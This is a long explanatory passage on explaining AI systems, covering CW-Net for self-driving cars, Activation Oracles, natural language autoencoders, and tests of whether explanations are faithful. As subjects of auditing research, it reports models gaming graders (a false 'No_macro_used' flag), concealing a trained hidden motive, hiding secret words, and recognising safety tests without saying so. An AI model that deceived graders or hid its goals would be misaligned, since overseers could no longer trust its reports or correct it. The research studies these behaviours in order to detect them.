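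*GridDriver* (2026) instead uses one language model to both plan the route and write the explanation. Changing the language influenced the planned route, which suggests the two are connected, but problems remained with tying the words to the scene and keeping the reasoning consistent.

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built CW-Net, which explains a car's driving through named concepts instead of free-form sentences, to connect the explanation more closely to how the car plans its path. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the system in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing driving network,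 where it converts the network's internal features into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". It learned these concepts from 130 million labelled scenes. The last part of the network has to plan the car's path from the concepts, and the car displays them as it drives.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a Motional engineer's account, describes a test car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display indicated that the planner had not, and later analysis confirmed that a backup braking system was stopping the car.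 A text generator trained on drivers' reasons would probably have given the cone and the cyclist as the reasons too, since a person would say the same.

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", in contrast to natural-language explanations that people can understand but that may be inaccurate. The claim is partly well founded because the concept scores do determine the planned path. It is less certain that each score means what its name suggests. Showing the imaginary stopped vehicle was useful because it revealed a mistake that affected the driving. But a planner could also use a score for something other than what its label describes, and the display would look the same.

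The explanations also describe the planner with CW-Net installed, not the original planner. The researchers trained the modified planner to imitate the original's decisions, and Tomov reports that their driving performance differed by less than 1%. As with any surrogate, similar driving doesn't establish that the original planner made its decisions in the same way.

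## Training a language model to read another model's internal states

CW-Net can display only the concepts its builders taught it, such as "close to cyclist". Engineers can list much of what matters on a road, but nobody can list everything a language model might represent. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences.

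A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. At each layer, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, for every token. Activations can hold information that never reaches the model's output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only what such a model writes may therefore miss more of what goes wrong.

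One training task for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for example, forbade macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Anyone reading the script could see that this was false, but not why the variable was there. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that a tool translated the model's activations into text that mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. The model's own output mentioned no grader. The translation is valuable if it describes the activations accurately, but a language model that had read only the script might have produced the same explanation.

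### Describing one neuron at a time

OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) took on a smaller task, describing a single neuron. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces one number, its activation, for each token. A language model receives passages that strongly activate the neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the *simulator*, receives only this description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

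Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Paris" and less strongly to "Seine".

| | Paris | lies | on | the | Seine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "city names" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Predicted from "place names" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |

This is a test of simulatability that uses a language model instead of a person. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of descriptions automatically, although a good description can score badly if the model misapplies it.

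Many neurons seemed to have no good short description. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that rebuild each activation from a few components in a long learned list. A language model can then label the components instead of the neurons.

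The labels still predict activity only partly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, scored published labels for components of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found an average correlation of 0.43. Cammarata now thinks the move away from neurons was based on a misreading. Ordinary improvements to the architecture of the same kind of image model made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. But an activation combines many neurons or components, so a person with a label for each still has to work out what they mean together.

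### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer questions about whole activations. They build on LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Their explainer, called an *Activation Oracle*, is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights.

A researcher first runs the target on some text and saves its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the number of that layer, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After its second layer, the oracle adds each saved activation, v, to its own activation at the matching placeholder, h:

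h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 100), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by the length of h gives (0, 5), and adding h gives (3, 9), which the oracle continues with. A saved activation of (0, 1) would have given the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h because overwriting h made the activations grow excessively during training.

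The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | What produced the activations | Example question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A conversation in which the assistant was following instructions about how to behave | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions |
| Classification | A text such as a film review | Is this sentiment positive? | Existing labels |
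| Nearby text | Between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens | Which tokens came before or after this? | The rest of the text |

The third task needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training an oracle with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one high-end chip. Oracles trained on all three tasks did best in ten of twelve comparisons.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared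 with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

The oracle was also compared with methods that use only inputs and outputs. The best of these was to write the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle did at least as well on two of three secret-keeping tasks. On the third, the model's outputs revealed more than the oracle could find in its activations.

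### Turning an activation into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which usually come from the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, avoid the need for such questions with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of language models that both start from the target's weights. The *verbaliser* turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the paragraphs must have contained much of its information.

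Training reduces the average squared error:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is the activation, z is the text that the verbaliser writes about it, AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from that text, and E is the average over many activations and texts. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. This is the R-squared formula from the discussion of surrogates, applied to activations. If activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5 and the rebuilt ones are off by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

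A verbaliser that has never received an activation writes nonsense, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would need to consider to predict the next token. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. Opus never sees the activations, so the descriptions at this stage are plausible guesses. Training on them brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

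To tie the text more closely to the activations, the next stage rewards the verbaliser more for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation with less error. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. By the end of this stage, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

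The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. A penalty for drifting from the starting model helps prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

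### Editing the description

If a description captures something that the target uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the target's output predictably. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

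The researchers rewrote that text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations. The researchers took the difference between the two, scaled it, and added it to the target's real activation at the line break. About half of the attempts worked, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Others were garbled. When the researchers instead replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change.

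The successful edits suggest that the model had represented the rhyme in advance, but adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applied the difference as before, odd answers became much more common. Neither word names a number, so the edit must have affected an earlier step in the choice. However, small changes to the prompt could change how often the model chose even numbers.

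### From a description to a cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a reply in a different language, the NLA's text referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

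This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, perhaps that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but not the replies. They searched the data and found examples of this. The NLA was most useful here as a source of hypotheses, because the researchers could confirm this one without trusting the NLA.

An auditing benchmark tested whether an AI agent could carry out a similar investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target had learned about these biases as a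 documented phenomenon, not just list its odd habits.

Agents with an NLA could do this without any access to the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. Agents that could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit, such as the chocolate, with the idea of reward-model bias.

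The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had, so its weights held some knowledge of them. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea behind them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to find out whether Opus 4.6 represents a safety test as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether the NLA's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. It did in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was in a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, though,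 signs of awareness appeared less often in the NLA's text than in the model's own writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

### Invented details

NLA text often includes false claims about the input. In one test, the NLA described an input about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the input didn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the input's topic, and claims about general themes are right more often than claims about names or quotations.

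The training method may be one reason for the false claims, because it barely penalises the verbaliser for a false detail that the reconstructor has learned to ignore. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

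Claims that appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust isolated details. They applied this to a test in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces causes through the network supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator.

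All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors most want to rely on claims about what the model was planning or suspected, but nobody has comparable known answers to check those against.

### Oracles with a blind spot

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle reads a model worse after training on that model's own activations. They trained versions of the open model Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from these versions and compared them with an oracle trained on the original Qwen. The results were clearest for models trained only to give hints about their word.

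| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon". This remained true when a single target model hid both words. A simple classifier could detect the secret word from the oracle's activations, so the information reached the oracle but not its answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's extra weights from its middle layers, the probability of the right word recovered considerably.

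A likely reason is that "leaf" was present in the activations throughout the oracle's training but was hardly ever the right answer, so ignoring it would have improved the oracle's training score. If so, an oracle could also miss anything else that its target represents all the time, including a hidden goal. The study covers only one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Training a reader on its target doesn't always create a blind spot, since the NLA in the auditing benchmark started from the target's own weights and still found the hidden motive.

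### How much confidence to place in an answer

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often give an answer even when it is likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared several ways for an auditor to tell which answers to trust, using four oracles and 20 secret words.

The obvious way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how often the most common answer comes up. An auditor who knows the 20 possible words can instead compare the probabilities the oracle gives to each of them, a method called forced choice. The last three columns of this table give the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

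| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful sign of whether its answer is right. The Gemma 2 oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, though only about a fifth of its answers were right. Agreement between repeated answers is a much better indicator.

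Forced choice raised accuracy for every oracle. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In those cases, the oracles picked the right word between a third and a half of the time under forced choice. As with the blind spots, the oracle had information that its written answer left out. But forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

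### Reading the activation or guessing from context

An activation contains much information about the text that produced it, so a reader model might recover part of that text and draw its own conclusions from it. Suppose a user mentions vodka. A reader model that recovered this word might write that the user is Russian, even if the target model had not concluded this. The statement would look like a discovery about the target model, but an ordinary language model could have produced it from the conversation alone.

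There is evidence that readers do this. NLAs sometimes copy sentences from the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score well on all five of the tests they used to track an NLA's progress. Questions can also lead readers to guess. In oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained themselves, rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one of these oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about choosing a memorable brand name.

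To rule out guessing, a test has to ask for something that the text doesn't contain. Earlier researchers had trained models on facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then given the models a prompt containing only a person's name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA readers did little better than chance at recovering the other facts from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with 100 fictional people. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The task may be hard even for a good reader, because the open models' own knowledge was patchy. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did barely better than chance when the same questions needed a yes or no.

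The secret-word tests are stronger evidence because the word never appears in the target's text, so an oracle that received no activations could be right at most one time in 20. All four of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles did better than this with every method. However, some of their wrong answers repeated a word from the target's prompt or from the question, as would be expected from guessing based on context. The same oracle can evidently both read activations and guess from context, and its sentences look much the same in either case.

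An NLA's verbaliser receives a single activation, so it has less material from which to draw its own conclusions than a model that reads the whole conversation. But it is still a large language model and could describe something that the activation only weakly suggests. The champagne test examined the target directly and found that it went on replying in Russian without the obvious clue. This is evidence, separate from the NLA's description, that the target had represented the user as Russian.

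### Whether a model explains itself best

Oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of their targets. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by training several models to describe the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the descriptions with a simulator, as in the work on neurons.

| Explainer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 0.49 |
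| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with no training as an explainer (best of five settings) | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after a step to align its activations with the target's | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without that step | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*. The table suggests that much of it comes from a shared activation format. An earlier version of Llama did as well as the target. A larger and more capable model did badly until the researchers trained a conversion between the two sets of activations. The untrained copy could use the target's activations to some extent, and it did better than a trained Qwen.

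A model also has an advantage in explaining itself when the explainer isn't given the target's activations. In another experiment, the target was Qwen3 8B, which answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainers had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen's predictions were completely correct 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, Qwen's figure was only 9%, so access to its own workings was of little use until it had learned to report on them. Part of its advantage may come from still being nearly identical to the target, which lets it predict the target's answer by working out its own.

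*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies this to catching bad behaviour. It adds an *observer* role to the target model. The observer shares the target's weights and can use the target's activations for the whole conversation, but its training rewards only accurate answers about what the target does. Tests covered problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Each score is the chance that a method rates a case of bad behaviour as more suspicious than a harmless one.

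| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer inside the target | 0.91 |
| A more capable model that reads the transcript | 0.83 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.80 |
| Asking the target directly | 0.78 |

Two larger models that received the observer's training data, but did not share the target's weights, scored only 0.68 and 0.65. This is good evidence that access to the target's computation helps, but it doesn't establish that the observer reports internal states. Training compared the observer's answers only with the target's visible behaviour, so the observer may simply have learned to predict that behaviour. Because it shares the target's weights, it could also inherit the target's problems.

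### Use in monitoring

In that comparison, the Activation Oracle did slightly worse than a capable model that only read the transcript. Reading activations is therefore most promising when the transcript contains little evidence of what investigators are looking for, such as a secret word or a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Even in these cases, investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so covering every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

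*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public access to NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B through Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of models. Lin and Chanin highlighted confabulation as a problem and asked for reliable benchmarks that developers can't easily game. In informal experiments, the verbaliser sometimes gave sensible labels to the components of a sparse autoencoder, although it had never trained on them. But when Lin and Chanin used the reconstructor to turn existing labels back into those components, the results were almost always very poor.

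Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future audits to check whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

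## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

Most claims that explainers make, including those about what a language model was planning, can't be checked against a known correct answer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate them. Even perfect fidelity doesn't solve this problem, because it can't distinguish the lender's formula from a stored list of the same scores.

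Looking at an explanation does little to show whether it is true of the model. If a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the model may have relied on the grass or the explainer may be wrong, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can't confidently tell which. A faulty explainer could also highlight the dog when the model relied on the grass. Even so, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that about one in three of some 300 papers proposing new explainers evaluated them with anecdotal evidence.

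Researchers have devised many automatic tests to replace this kind of inspection. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and merged the measures they found into 41 groups. They sort the groups by the type of explanation, by how much of the surrounding system the test involves, and by seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their word for truth to the model), continuity, consistency and efficiency. An explanation can be short, plausible and quick to produce without being true of the model. The main tests of fidelity change one thing and check the effect.

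| Test | What the researcher changes | What should follow if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The features that the explanation marks | The target's output changes a lot |
| Randomisation | The target's weights, or the labels it learns from | The explanation changes too |
| Planted cause | The training data, so that the target has to use a known feature | The explanation marks that feature |
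| Comparison | The explainer | Explainers that measure the same thing agree |
| Prediction | The input | Someone with the explanation can predict the new output |

### Removing the features that are said to matter

The effects of removing individual inputs can't simply be added together. For the approved loan applicant, removing her steady income lowers the score by 0.7 and removing her clean record lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by only 0.8, because the first two figures both include the same 0.4.

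A removal test makes the opposite error when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a second lender gives 0.6 for a clean record or a guarantor, with nothing extra for having both, and 0.4 for a steady income. For an applicant with all three, removing the clean record changes nothing, because she still has the guarantor. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a removal test will wrongly make whichever of two such features is removed first look useless.

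Researchers have devised several scores that test an explanation by removing features. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when the features marked by the explanation are removed, and a large fall is good. *Sufficiency* is how far the output falls when only those features are kept, and a small fall is good. The two scores favour different explanations for the second lender's applicant.

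| Feature that the explanation marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 0.4 |
| Steady income | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Another score, *infidelity*, tests the numbers in an attribution:

infidelity = E[ (sum of the removed features' numbers − fall in the output)² ]

The average, E, runs over whichever removals the researcher chooses to try. For the first lender's approved applicant, that choice decides which attribution wins.

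| Attribution (income, clean record) | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing either one or both |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effects (0.7, 0.5) | 0 | 0.053 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.3) | 0.040 | 0.027 |

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A developer's report that one explainer is "more faithful" than another therefore depends partly on which score the developer chose.

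### Inputs the target has never met

With images, researchers usually replace the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the target's accuracy falls. But the target wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, so the original network must have failed largely because they were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

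Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains a new network on altered pictures. The explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test picture, and the researcher replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour before training. The better the explainer, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues compared explainers with a random ranking and a simple edge-finding filter, neither of which uses the target model.

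Three common methods did no better than the random ranking. The first, the plain *gradient*, measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The second, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The third, *Guided Backpropagation*, discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results from 15 noisy copies of each picture, did far better.

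ROAR takes a lot of computation, since the study had to train five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. It also tests retrained networks rather than the model being explained. Suppose an explainer correctly identifies steady income as a feature that a lender's model uses, and the researcher deletes that feature. A retrained model could use the applicants' payslips instead and be just as accurate, so the test would reject the explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores, and finds that blurring an attribution often improves its score.

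The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, much as the parts a selector marks can encode a prediction. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later test called ROAD handled this by filling the removed regions with estimated content instead of retraining.

Any such test still needs something to replace the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the ranking changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even with a linear model. For example, if the model's score is 3a + b, and an input has a = 1 and b = 5, setting b to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3, so b matters more. But adding noise to a changes the score three times as much as adding the same amount to b. In their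 proof, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when zeros replace the features, and the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds noise.

The reverse test starts with a blank picture and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but 80% of the score came from pictures very unlike the training data. None of the usual replacements for removed pixels both removed the information and kept the picture natural. Picard and colleagues improve this trade-off by generating a replacement for each target model that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, the same two methods always ranked highest when the researchers removed features, but which of the two came first depended on the replacement.

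### Scrambling the target

An explainer that always gave steady income as the reason for a decision would often seem right to a loan officer. The easiest way to detect this is to replace the numbers in the lender's model with random ones and generate another explanation. If the explainer still gives steady income as the reason, it isn't describing the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image network. They randomised a trained network's weights one layer after another, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. That network had learned nothing about what the pictures showed, so its maps should have differed from those of one trained on the correct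 labels.

The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all. The maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled much of the network, so someone judging by eye could have taken them for real explanations, although the signs of the values in the maps had become unrelated to the original ones.

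Failing the test doesn't always mean that a method's maps are unrelated to the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of them. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object the network was trained to label, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network.

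An unfaithful explanation can also pass the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that maps of pure noise get nearly ideal scores, because two random maps have nothing in common. They also found that a scrambled network can keep much of its behaviour. Many image networks have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output, and a faithful map should then barely change either. The test can rule out an explainer that never responds to changes in the model, but the size of the change in the maps is a poor way to rank the others.

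### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also plant a feature in the data so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should show, but it is difficult to make sure that the target model uses that feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, combined objects and backgrounds to control which mattered more, and found that some methods were more likely than others to wrongly rate features as more important. Zhou and colleagues argue that if both the object and the background predict the label, a model may use either one, so nobody can be sure which explanation is correct.

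For their own method, they took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network could beat guessing only by using the altered region. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and a faithful map of any of these should have put nearly all its importance in that region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there, but the region covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

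Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed in *Feature salience* that finding the planted feature isn't enough. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since they became much less accurate when it no longer went with dogs.

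Five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures for all the networks, including those trained without any watermarked pictures. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The methods behaved much like an edge detector, and they gave the watermark less importance when the researchers changed only how brightness was stored, using small numbers for bright pixels instead of large ones.

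If Clark and colleagues had tested only the first group of networks, all five methods would have seemed to succeed. A test with a planted feature therefore needs a second target that doesn't use that feature, which LIME's experiment with wolves and huskies lacked.

Some benchmarks build the target by hand to avoid doubts about what a network has learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data in which researchers can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input. But even when the formula is known, more than one attribution can be correct. The lender's formula gave the approved applicant a different correct set of Shapley values for each of four baselines. XAI-Units normally uses a baseline of zero, so an explainer that gives correct values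 for another baseline could score lower.

### When explainers disagree

People who have no correct explanation to check against often try several explainers and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explainers disagreed.

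The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order features that the user selects. Results for the top k features can depend heavily on k. For example, the approved applicant's Shapley values are 0.50 for income and 0.30 for a clean record when the baseline is an applicant with neither feature, but 0.12 and 0.28 when it is the average of the 100 applicants. The two explanations share both features when k is 2 but none when k is 1.

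Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on several kinds of data. For a network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For pictures, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and a method called SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels.

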